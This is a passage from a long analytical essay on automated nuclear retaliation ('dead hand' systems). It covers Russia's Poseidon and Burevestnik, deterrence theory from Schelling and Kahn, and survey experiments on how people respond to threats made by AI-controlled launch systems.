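| 25 knots (46 km/h), about as fast as a Virginia-class submarine | 173 hours |
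| 54 knots (100 km/h) | 80 hours |
| 70 knots (130 km/h), Lemmer's estimate of top speed | 62 hours |
| 100 knots (185 km/h), the highest published claim | 43 hours |

The slower times may be more realistic, because Poseidon would make a lot of noise at full speed and might have to slow down to avoid detection by sonar. Khabarovsk could shorten the trip by sailing closer to the target first, but even from 1,000 km away, Poseidon would need ten hours at 100 km/h.

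Poseidon therefore cannot help a leader who has minutes to respond to an attack. It could not destroy enemy missiles before they launched, and it cannot reach silos far inland. Nilsen describes it as a second-strike weapon for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war, and Lemmer concludes that it offers revenge. Some analysts call it a "third-strike" weapon because it might arrive days after the other weapons.

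Its slowness would matter less in a surprise attack, because the target would not know the weapon was coming. Lemmer mentions an argument by Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer, that Russia could use Poseidon to cripple the American fleet in port at Norfolk or San Diego. Russia would still have to hope that the vehicle stayed hidden for days and that submarines already at sea did not retaliate.

### Recall, orders and decisions under way

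A long journey gives leaders time to change their minds. Suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire 24 hours after launch. At 100 km/h, Poseidon has covered 2,400 km and has another 56 hours to go. Unlike a bomber, it has no crew who could turn back, so if nobody can stop it, it will destroy a city more than two days after the war has ended.

Lemmer lists recall among the main unanswered questions about the weapon. A recall message would be difficult to deliver at depth because seawater absorbs radio waves. Navies use very low frequencies to reach submarines, but a 20-kilohertz signal loses 63 percent of its remaining strength every 1.8 metres. An 80-hertz signal, in the extremely low band used to reach deeper submarines, loses the same share about every 28 metres. At a depth of 1,000 metres, even that signal would be more than a thousand trillion times weaker than just below the surface.

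Poseidon could receive radio messages by rising toward the surface at set times or by trailing an antenna nearer the surface. Either would make it easier to find. If it listened only at set times, it would also miss any message sent in between by a station that was destroyed before repeating it. Sound travels much farther than radio underwater, but a sound signal carries little information, and an enemy could hear it too.

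Designers also have a reason to leave recall out. A channel that lets Moscow stop the weapon might also let an enemy stop it by stealing or imitating the code. Recall therefore helps meet the "never" demand but makes the "always" demand harder to meet. It would also be useless if the people who held the codes were dead.

Poseidon's degree of autonomy depends on how Russia plans to use it. In one of two possibilities Lemmer describes, it would be a single-use weapon that travels straight to a city chosen before launch, with no further contact. Its computers would control the reactor, track its position without satellite signals, avoid obstacles and determine when it had arrived. These tasks are difficult, but none involves choosing whom to attack.

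Poseidon could instead roam the oceans for months, staying in touch with commanders until they ordered an attack. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted by 凤凰网, said it could wait motionless somewhere in the ocean and start as soon as it received a signal. There have also been rumours of a version called Skif that would wait on the seabed. Special ships would have to put it there and retrieve it, but an enemy could not eliminate it by sinking a submarine. If Poseidon is as heavy as Russian media report, it could stay still only on the seabed.

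Russia's defence ministry has said that Poseidon can attack aircraft carriers as well as coasts. Attacking carriers would require much more independent judgement, because they move. A carrier group moving at 25 knots could travel 3,700 km during Poseidon's 80-hour journey. To find it, the vehicle would need fresh information from commanders, or would have to search with its own sonar and identify the right ships. A mistake could mean a multi-megaton attack on another country's fleet or on merchant ships. Several analysts doubt that Poseidon could attack carriers at all, partly because communicating could give away its position.

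### Defeating defences that do not yet exist

Putin says Russia is building these weapons because of American missile defence. The United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. In his 2018 speech, Putin warned that American defences would eventually "result in the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential". Poseidon travels underwater, so interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot stop it.

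James Mattis, then US defence secretary, replied that Poseidon did not change the strategic balance because Russia could already hit American cities with missiles. His argument is strong for now, since those missiles could reach their targets in half an hour instead of three days and could also hit inland targets.

But Putin's argument is about the future. Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel, two American arms control experts, have described Poseidon as a possible "hedge" in case missile defences become much better. Such a hedge would make some sense if Russia had no cheaper way to overcome those defences. Michael Kofman, an expert on the Russian military, thinks that improving existing systems would have been "infinitely cheaper". Russia is also improving those systems.

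Poseidon also depends on the submarine that carries it. If that submarine survives an attack, an ordinary missile submarine might have survived too. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton has asked why Russia would build a special class of submarines when a weapon with unlimited range could leave from a pier. A seabed version would not depend on a submarine surviving the attack, but nobody has confirmed that Russia has one.

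Intimidation may explain some of the investment. *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek article on Gazzetta.gr based on the Telegraph's reporting, says that William Alberque, a former NATO and US arms control official, sees Poseidon as a retaliatory weapon that is also valuable for the uncertainty it creates. The article also describes a Russian television host, Vladimir Solovyov, suggesting that the British should get three days to learn to breathe underwater before a Poseidon attack. Richard Connolly, a specialist in Russian defence policy, told the Telegraph that such an attack was extremely unlikely unless a nuclear war had already begun. Poseidon could intimidate without working particularly well, which is another reason to treat Russian claims about it with caution.

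### Burevestnik and the accident near Nyonoksa

Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is meant to fly low and follow unpredictable routes around missile defences. Its reactor is meant to free it from the limits of ordinary fuel. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, said it flew 14,000 km in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) takes his figures from an official transcript. The figures imply an average speed of about 930 km/h, roughly that of an airliner. At that speed, a flight of 8,000 km would take more than eight hours.

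Russia released no video of the flight. By 2019 it had tested the missile at least 13 times with only two partial successes, according to American intelligence and Western analysts cited in Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In October 2025 Gerasimov told Putin that testing was successfully complete, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. But in May 2026 Putin said work was still in its "final stage". In August two Russian aircraft that track missile flights arrived on Novaya Zemlya, which Iversen saw as a possible sign of another test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

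The Burevestnik programme has probably killed people. On 8 August 2019 an explosion on an offshore platform near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea, killed five nuclear specialists and caused a brief rise in radiation. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that two servicemen also died, and Censor.NET reports that two people died later, presumably of radiation sickness. Russia never identified the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik.

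During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked on nuclear-powered missiles but gave them up as too dangerous. Burevestnik may leave a radioactive trail as it flies. Poseidon carries similar risks in peacetime, because a reactor small enough to fit inside it probably has little shielding. The head of Norwegian military intelligence told CNN in 2021 that there had already been radiological accidents, though Lemmer, who recounts the interview, does not describe them.

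Radio works far better in air than in deep water, so Russia could probably send Burevestnik a recall order more easily than it could reach Poseidon. Russia has not said whether the missile can receive one. Even if it can, a recalled missile would still have to land or crash with a nuclear warhead and a running reactor on board.

### How close they come to a dead hand

Perimeter is meant to get a launch order to the missiles after the leaders have died, while Poseidon is meant to get a warhead past enemy defences once somebody has given a launch order. If an attack killed Russia's leaders before they could act, a Poseidon aboard Khabarovsk would stay in its tube unless the crew had advance authority or received an order from elsewhere.

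Poseidon resembles a dead hand more closely after launch, because it could carry out retaliation days after everyone who ordered it had died, with no further human decision. An ICBM also needs no further decision after launch, but its flight lasts only about half an hour.

That difference would matter most after a false alarm. Suppose a Russian leader receives a convincing report of incoming missiles and orders Poseidon to launch. Half an hour later nothing has exploded, and Moscow realizes the report was wrong. If Poseidon had a working recall system, Russia would have more than three days to use it, which would make Poseidon safer in this respect than any ballistic missile. Otherwise, Russia could only warn the target country and hope that its navy found the vehicle in time. Perimeter would not have launched missiles in this case, because it waits for nuclear explosions.

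A Poseidon that waited in the ocean would come closest to a true dead hand. Boltenkov describes it as starting when it receives a signal, so someone must still decide to send one. Russia could instead program it to attack if it detected nuclear explosions or lost contact with Moscow for a set time. No public evidence shows that Russia has done this or plans to, but satellite images and sea trials would not reveal the change because it would be in the software.

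## Deterrence theory: when an automatic threat adds anything

A country threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will not save anyone already killed. Retaliation might still destroy weapons the enemy held back, but it would also kill millions and could provoke further strikes. Yarynich thought Perimeter's duty officers might refuse to launch for this reason. A British prime minister can privately tell a submarine commander to hold fire.

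An attacker who expects the other side to be reluctant to retaliate may gamble that it won't. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), call credibility the fundamental problem that the nuclear revolution created. A dead hand seems to solve it, because nobody has to decide to retaliate after the attack. How much this improves deterrence depends on how much the attacker already doubted that retaliation would come, and on whether the attacker believes the system exists.

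### Chicken and the missing steering wheel

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, showed that a person can sometimes gain by giving up a choice. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1, B: +1 |
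| A drives on | A: +1, B: −1 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Each driver wants to drive on while the other swerves. If B pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, B can no longer turn. A must then either swerve and lose 1 or crash and lose 10, so A swerves and B wins. The tactic fails if A doesn't see this happen, and if A has just thrown out a wheel too, they crash.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this logic to automated launch systems. Joshua Schwartz is a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz is the critic of the American dead-hand proposals. A leader has good reason not to carry out a nuclear threat against a rival who can retaliate, but a computer program follows its instructions regardless of the consequences, unless its designers told it to weigh them. A leader who switches on such a program gives up the ability to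 back down, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel.

B can give A reason to swerve without completely convincing A that B will drive on. If A thinks B will drive on with probability *x*, A's average payoff is 1 − 11*x* from driving on and −*x* from swerving, so A does better to swerve whenever *x* is more than 10 percent. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, A would do better to swerve whenever *x* was more than 1 percent.

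Schwartz and Horowitz explain Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" with his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. The other may give in to make him come back. A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can likewise raise the risk of one, and a frightened rival may back down.

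An automated system could deter rivals both by committing its owner to respond when certain conditions are met and by frightening them because it might go wrong. A War on the Rocks article on Schelling and AI warns that faster decisions, reduced human agency and false information add chance to a crisis. Unlike Schelling's climber, who can see the edge and choose how close to stand, a leader who relied on such a system would not know how much risk he was running and could not easily reduce it once the rival had given way.

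### Kahn's six tests

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the most complete commitment possible in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine is a $10 billion device, perhaps buried thousands of feet underground, that can destroy all human life. A computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode there. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt from the book in Air Force Magazine, explains that he meant the machine as a caricature of the strategic thinking of his day.

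According to a Hudson Institute paper, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does well on the first four. It threatens the attacker's whole population, nobody can stop it, an enemy who knows about it has little reason to doubt it, and it could replace forces that cost far more. It does poorly on accidents, because a programming mistake could end the world. Kahn called coding errors "an important technical consideration" but set them aside.

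He objected mainly that nobody could control the machine. If deterrence failed for any reason, it would kill too many people "too automatically", with no chance to intervene. Giving national leaders a switch would not satisfy him either, because he doubted that countries would spend billions to give a few individuals power over the lives of everyone on Earth. He thought most decision-makers would rather surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy such a machine.

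A dead hand connected to ordinary missiles is closer to what Kahn called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which two countries would automatically destroy each other if deterrence failed. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. Perimeter, as most insiders described it, kept some control through its duty officers, but it was secret, so it could not persuade the Americans of anything. The AI system that Lowther and McGiffin propose would be public and therefore more persuasive. It offers much less control, because they describe no way to stop a response in automatic mode.

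### How much a dead hand adds

An attacker might escape retaliation because the victim's leaders choose not to order it or have too few weapons left, or because the attack has killed them before they can. A simple formula separates these cases. Let *q* be the chance that a decapitation attack succeeds. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation if the leaders are alive and able to give orders, and *d* the chance if they are dead or cut off. The overall chance of retaliation is then

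*R* = (1 − *q*)*r* + *qd*

If an attacker estimates *q* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.9, and nobody can retaliate without the leaders, then *d* is 0 and *R* is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. A dead hand that works 80 percent of the time raises *d* to 0.8, which adds 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and brings *R* to 0.84. Nobody knows the real values for any country. But a dead hand affects only the second term of the formula, so it adds the most when decapitation is likely to succeed.

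A dead hand that more than doubles the chance of retaliation may still prevent no attacks, because a 36 percent chance of suffering a nuclear strike would already deter a government with no urgent reason to attack. The dead hand matters more if the rival expects a nuclear war anyway.

For simplicity, assume the rival cares only about minimizing its own chance of suffering a nuclear strike. In a calm year, it might put that chance at 1 percent if it does nothing, so it has no reason to attack whether or not the other country has a dead hand. In a severe crisis, it might put the chance at 50 percent. Attacking first would then look safer if the other country had no dead hand, because the chance of being struck would fall to 36 percent, but more dangerous if it had one, because the chance would rise to 84 percent. On these assumptions, the dead hand changes the rival's decision only when the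 rival puts its chance of being struck if it waits between 36 and 84 percent.

Surikov claimed that knowledgeable Soviet leaders preferred to strike first if they expected an attack. A dead hand could deter leaders who think this way, but it could also make them more fearful, because a false alarm might still get their country hit even if it held back.

### Secrets and bluffs

The attacker's decision depends on what it believes, which may have little to do with what the other country has built. If the attacker thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the dead hand exists, that possibility raises its estimate of *R* by only a quarter of 0.48, or 0.12, to 0.48. The owner knows whether the dead hand exists and can use the correct figure. The table compares the two estimates.

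| Situation | Attacker's estimate of *R* | Owner's estimate of *R* |
|---|---|---|
| No dead hand, and the attacker suspects none | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Real but completely secret | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Real, and the attacker thinks it 25 percent likely | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Real, and the attacker is certain of it | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| A bluff that the attacker thinks 25 percent likely to be true | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| A bluff that the attacker fully believes | 0.84 | 0.36 |

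In the final years of the Cold War, Perimeter belonged in the second row. It could not deter the United States, but it could still give a Soviet leader much less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. If he could be 90 percent sure of retaliating by launching at once, waiting would have reduced that figure to 36 percent without Perimeter, but only to 84 percent with it.

Secrecy would also make sense if disclosure made the system easier to destroy, as Hoffman guessed Soviet officials feared. If the Americans learned where to aim and *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.2, *R* would be 0.48 for both sides. Disclosure would then have added 12 percentage points of deterrence but lowered the Soviet Union's confidence in its own ability to retaliate by 36 points. Secrecy was the sensible choice only if Soviet leaders worried more about being able to answer an attack than about deterring one.

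A government could also claim to have a dead hand that it has not built. This is tempting because, as the bottom rows of the table show, it raises the rival's estimate without the risk of a machine malfunctioning. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that rivals would have good reason to be suspicious. Leaders rarely like to give up control of important decisions. A state is also very unlikely to let anyone inspect the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, so even a government that had built the system would have trouble proving it.

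Schwartz and Horowitz think some claims to have automated nuclear retaliation could still be believable. AI has improved so fast that the technology no longer sounds impossible. A government losing a war might take risks it would normally refuse, and an autocrat who distrusts his military has a motive to bypass it. Spies and intercepted messages might help a rival judge whether the claim is true. A leader who publicly announces that the system is on also risks his reputation, because rivals who caught him lying would be slower to believe him next time.

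Even a real dead hand is a weaker commitment than throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The other driver can see that the wheel is gone, and nobody can put it back in time. Outsiders cannot see whether software is in automatic mode, and the leader who switched it on can presumably switch it off. Being able to switch it off hardly matters for deterring a strike that would kill the leaders, since they could not do so afterward, but it matters a great deal when living leaders use the threat to coerce an opponent.

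### Using the threat to coerce

Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats to stop an enemy from doing other very provocative things. Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a more aggressive version of the second use of deterrence. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO comes to Estonia's aid.

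Russia's leaders would be alive and in contact with their forces, so *q* is 0 and the formula reduces to *R* = *r*. But *r* would be low, because carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation. If NATO put *r* at 5 percent and automation raised it to 80 percent, the gain would be 75 percentage points, more than the 48 points that a dead hand added against decapitation. Automation could therefore look more attractive for coercion than for defence.

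But NATO would have reason to doubt the 80 percent. Once NATO forces began to move, Russia's leaders would have a strong incentive to switch the system off. An intervention is also much harder to define as a trigger than a nuclear explosion. Sensors would have to distinguish it from an exercise or a shipment of supplies, and NATO could start with steps too small to set the system off. If the system launched by mistake, Russia would probably suffer a nuclear attack over a war it had chosen to start.

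Nuclear coercion may not work even without these complications. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* discusses research by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Matthew Kroenig, however, thinks they can be effective tools of coercion. The United States tried nuclear blackmail in the Taiwan Strait Crisis, as did Pakistan in the Kargil War with India.

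No threat is likely to make a nuclear-armed country give up its territory or its regime, as Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain in an 80,000 Hours interview. Theorists such as Schelling and Robert Jervis argue that the side willing to run the greater risk usually wins a nuclear crisis, and a nuclear-armed country will run enormous risks to protect its territory or keep its regime in power. An automated threat would have a better chance over something the target cares about less. But Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys of British politicians and the public found that automation had only a modest effect even when the stake was Estonia.

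Kahn also described an automated form of coercion, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program a computer to blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn predicted that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine, so the two codes could not both be obeyed. Like drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels, neither side could then avoid disaster by backing down.

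### What secure submarines change

A country whose submarines can survive an attack can also raise *d* by giving the crews instructions in advance, as Britain does, or by ensuring that a commander who can reach them survives. If retaliation by these means would work 75 percent of the time after the leaders had died, *R* would be 0.36 + (0.6 × 0.75), or 0.81, without a dead hand.

In general, a decapitation strike reduces the chance of retaliation by *q*(*r* − *d*). When *d* is 0, as in the first example, the strike reduces *R* from 0.9 to 0.36, which gives an enemy a strong reason to attempt one. With the submarines, *R* falls only to 0.81. The closer *d* is to *r*, the less the attacker gains by killing the leadership, even if the strike is almost certain to succeed.

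The country could still add a dead hand as a second route to retaliation. If the two routes worked or failed independently, both would fail 5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.2), so *d* would be 0.95 and *R* would be 0.93. The dead hand would add 12 percentage points instead of 48. In the earlier example of a frightened rival, it would make a difference only if the rival put its own chance of being hit between 81 and 93 percent, and so already thought nuclear war was close to certain.

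The submarines raise *d* only if their crews have orders and obey them. A dead hand that sent orders to submarines would also depend on the crews obeying them, unless it could launch the missiles without the crews.

Survivable forces also give leaders time. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Schelling argued for strategic forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. A country that trusts its second strike can wait without an automatic system. Perimeter was supposed to let a country wait even if it doubted that its weapons and communications would survive.

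Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against what they call the "automated threat trap", because a country that feels secure has less reason to automate. They acknowledge that this reasoning applies to defensive automation. Stronger forces would do less to stop coercion. Britain always has nuclear submarines at sea, yet some members of its parliament became more willing to back down when the threat against them was automated.

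### If AI makes decapitation easier

All this assumes that the submarines stay hidden and that orders can reach them. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy said the most important question about AI and global security is whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence. If AI helped an enemy find leaders, break their communications or track submarines, there might again be a case for a dead hand.

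The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how this might happen. A much more advanced AI could combine data from many sensors to detect the wakes or tiny temperature changes that submarines leave, and locate missiles on trucks and trains more quickly. It could also produce convincing fakes of people in the nuclear chain of command. An enemy might use these fakes to confuse the leadership's orders, which would have some of the effects of decapitation without killing anyone.

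By the formula, a dead hand adds more against an attack on the leaders than against one that also destroys the weapons. If AI raised *q* from 0.6 to 0.9 and left the weapons alone, *R* without a dead hand or submarine instructions would fall to 0.09. A dead hand that still worked 80 percent of the time would raise it to 0.81, so its contribution would grow from 48 percentage points to 72. But if AI also helped the enemy destroy most of the weapons, a dead hand would have few left to fire, and with *d* down to 0.2 it would raise *R* only to 0.27.

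A country that feared losing its weapons might therefore prefer a dead hand that fires on warning, before the enemy can destroy them, but this kind is also the most vulnerable to false alarms. The same AI could make the problem worse by feeding false signals to the sensors, or by finding the system's bunkers and communication links and attacking them first.

The Modern War Institute article argues that those searching for submarines probably wouldn't stay ahead for long, because AI can also help with hiding. For instance, swarms of underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and false images could corrupt an enemy's satellite data. Both sides might find it hard to tell who was ahead, which could encourage arms races but also discourage a first strike, since an attacker who might have missed a single submarine has a strong reason to hesitate.

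Deterrence may fail against an overconfident attacker. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, warns that some new technologies could make decision-makers overconfident and more willing to take risks. An enemy that wrongly believed its AI had found every submarine would act on that belief. A dead hand might not deter it, because the enemy might also believe it could disable the dead hand.

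Missile defence could create a similar incentive. The Modern War Institute article raises the possibility that Golden Dome, a planned American defence system, might lead rivals to consider automation necessary for retaliation. Interceptors work the same way whether a person or a machine launched the warhead, so a dead hand would help only if it launched more missiles than people could. Adding decoys or warheads would address the problem more directly.

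Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI could speed up conventional war so much that a country might automate its nuclear forces for fear of a rapid defeat and an attack on its leaders. North Korea already fears conventional strikes on its leadership, and it has no submarine force like Britain's that could retaliate afterward. Countries like this, with small or poorly protected arsenals, have the most to gain from a dead hand, but they also tend to have the weakest warning systems, so they may be the least able to run one safely.

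### Orlando's case for hesitation

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, thinks the search for certainty reflects a misunderstanding of deterrence. He made this argument in "Salvific User Error", a 2026 article in the journal Survival. According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he draws on Schelling and Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. He associates all three with human beings. Orlando believes doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a system that has to respond within minutes.

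Orlando's historical evidence is a series of false alarms that people caught. These cases show that hesitation can prevent a mistaken launch, but they do not directly show that it deters an attack. An enemy planning a first strike might be encouraged to learn that the other side's officers were likely to hesitate.

Human hesitation strengthens deterrence when it lets people stop a mistaken launch, even if it also makes retaliation a little less certain. A threat of punishment works only if the rival can avoid the punishment by behaving well, and restraint is safer for the rival when people can stop a mistaken launch. If a rival believes that a machine may launch by mistake however the rival behaves, it has less to gain from restraint, and in a crisis it may decide to attack the machine before it launches.

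Orlando accepts that certainty is the main advantage of a dead hand. He also concedes that under a ban on automated launch, potential attackers might always suspect that retaliation would be automatic, because nobody could be sure that every country was obeying the ban. He thinks this suspicion would strengthen deterrence, and compares it to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains leverage by seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. In the table, this is the bluff that an attacker thinks 25 percent likely to be true, which gives the country 12 points of extra deterrence without building anything.

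This helps his argument against building a dead hand. But if all the nuclear powers suspect one another of having automated systems, each has to worry about the others' malfunctions, and the suspicion might push some of them to build their own.

A country with vulnerable leaders, no reliable successor and no instructions for its surviving forces could deter some attacks with a dead hand that its enemies believed in. The benefit is much smaller for the United States, which has submarines at sea and several ways to send them orders. According to RTVI, Orlando also concludes that putting AI in charge of nuclear decisions would bring nuclear powers no security benefit at all, which goes too far.

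His trust in human judgement also needs some qualification. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. A leader might therefore keep the final decision and still make it badly. Orlando thinks that hypersonic weapons and ways of evading radar could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. A leader could wait beyond those three minutes and reconsider only if the country's weapons and chain of command could survive the attack.

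## Experiments on automated threats, trust in machines and AI in simulated crises

No government is known to have used a working automated launch system to threaten a rival during a crisis, so there is no known historical evidence of how well such a threat would work. Perimeter was secret, and North Korea has said it would strike automatically but has not revealed what would carry out the strike. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments. Some ask people how they would respond to an automated threat, or test how much they trust a machine's warning. Others put human teams or AI models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers.

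### A Russian threat over Estonia in 2030

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024, and registered their predictions beforehand. In their scenario, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend.

All respondents first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at his troops in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, but does not say what he would do in response. They were also told that Russian radar and satellites could detect either action. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support Britain and its allies in ignoring it.

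Respondents then read a more explicit version, in which Putin promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or aircraft. In the first two studies, half the respondents read that Putin would make the decision himself, and half read that he had handed it to an AI system that was connected to Russia's early-warning sensors and would launch automatically. Everyone then answered the questions again, which let Schwartz and Horowitz measure how each person's views changed and compare the two groups. They limited the threat to "at least one" weapon because a threat of all-out nuclear war might have seemed unbelievable whoever was in control.

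The first study surveyed 800 members of the public. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent.

People who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read the version in which Putin decided. They were also more inclined to back down, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

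Part of this effect might have come from the wording. The automated version stated that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin", which rules out any human override. For the second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the non-automated version. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant and could easily have been chance. In a later article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the gain in believability among the public at over 13 points. That figure probably comes from the second study, because they mention a sample of more than 1,000.

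### The members of parliament

The third study surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs), almost a fifth of the House of Commons, in October 2024. Because the sample was small, every MP read both explicit threats, in random order. The table gives their average answers.

| Question | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
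| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of Russian nuclear use by mistake if NATO does not cross it | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat barely changed how likely the MPs thought Russia was to fire (38.5 and 39.1 percent, not a statistically significant difference). But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of 10 or 11 people.

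That 9-point figure makes the effect look larger than the 7-point scale does because it comes from sorting the seven possible answers into two groups. An MP who moved from mild support to neutrality could count as having completely changed their mind. On the full scale, the average moved by 0.18 points, equivalent to fewer than one MP in five moving a single step. Both results were statistically significant, but the average MP still leaned toward defending Estonia.

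The MPs gave way more readily to the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their risk estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. An MP who thinks the risk is about 40 percent but could be far higher may prefer the safer choice. MPs might also have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The surveys did not test either explanation. The first study offers some evidence that more than believability was involved. Among the public, the belief that Russia would really fire accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to give way.

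People are poor at estimating the probability of rare events, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves. MPs put the chance of a mistaken Russian nuclear attack at 26 percent even without automation, which is extraordinarily high for a single crisis.

### Why the effects are small and what they measure

Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". One reason is that the explicit threat had already raised the perceived chance of nuclear use. Among MPs, moving from an ambiguous threat to an explicit one raised it by about 4 points, and automating the threat added less than 1. The scenario also made Russia's threats harder to believe, because Britain has its own nuclear weapons, NATO's founding treaty commits Britain to defend Estonia, and respondents had watched Putin make nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them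 out.

The surveys gave respondents little reason to doubt Putin's threats. Both explicit versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz included these details to compare the two threats at full strength. If some respondents had suspected a bluff, a weak result could have meant either that automation does not frighten people or that they did not believe the automated threat. A real government would seldom be so certain, because a dead hand is hard to prove, so the surveys probably overstate what an automated threat would achieve.

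The surveys also concern coercion rather than retaliation for a decapitation attack. An experiment on whether a dead hand deters such an attack would have to ask officials whether they would order one, and vary what they were told about the enemy's means of retaliating. The effect might be larger than in the Estonian case, because a dead hand would remove the attacker's hope of escaping retaliation. Or it might be close to zero, if almost no officials would order such an attack even without a dead hand.

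The MPs also answered alone and within minutes. In a real crisis, the decision would belong to the prime minister and cabinet, who could consult allies, wait for better intelligence, or take a small step to see whether the system reacted. They might be more cautious than the MPs because they would bear the responsibility, or bolder because they would not want to be seen abandoning an ally.

Explicit threats had drawbacks for the country making them. In the first study, they led the British public to see Russia as more threatening, to be more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and to be less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not measurably strengthen these reactions, perhaps because fear of Russia was already so high that it had little room to rise.

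The public did worry about malfunctions. In the first study, respondents put the chance of a mistaken Russian launch more than 13 points higher when the system was automated. MPs saw almost no difference, possibly because they expected Russia to test such a system thoroughly before using it.

### Trusting the alarm

The British public distrusted a hypothetical Russian machine, but people who work with a machine every day, as the duty officer of a semi-automatic dead hand would, may trust it too much.

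In the best-known test of this automation bias, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) asked experienced airline pilots to fly a simulator in which an automated system monitored the engines. The system falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments gave normal readings. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had indicated separately that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. Many later remembered seeing additional signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

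The false memories are particularly troubling for a nuclear command post. Requiring an officer to confirm an attack from a second source works only if he looks at that source. If the first alarm convinces him, he may believe that he has checked the second without having done so. In David Hoffman's account of Perimeter, the bunker crew had to confirm three conditions, and the same system reported on most of them.

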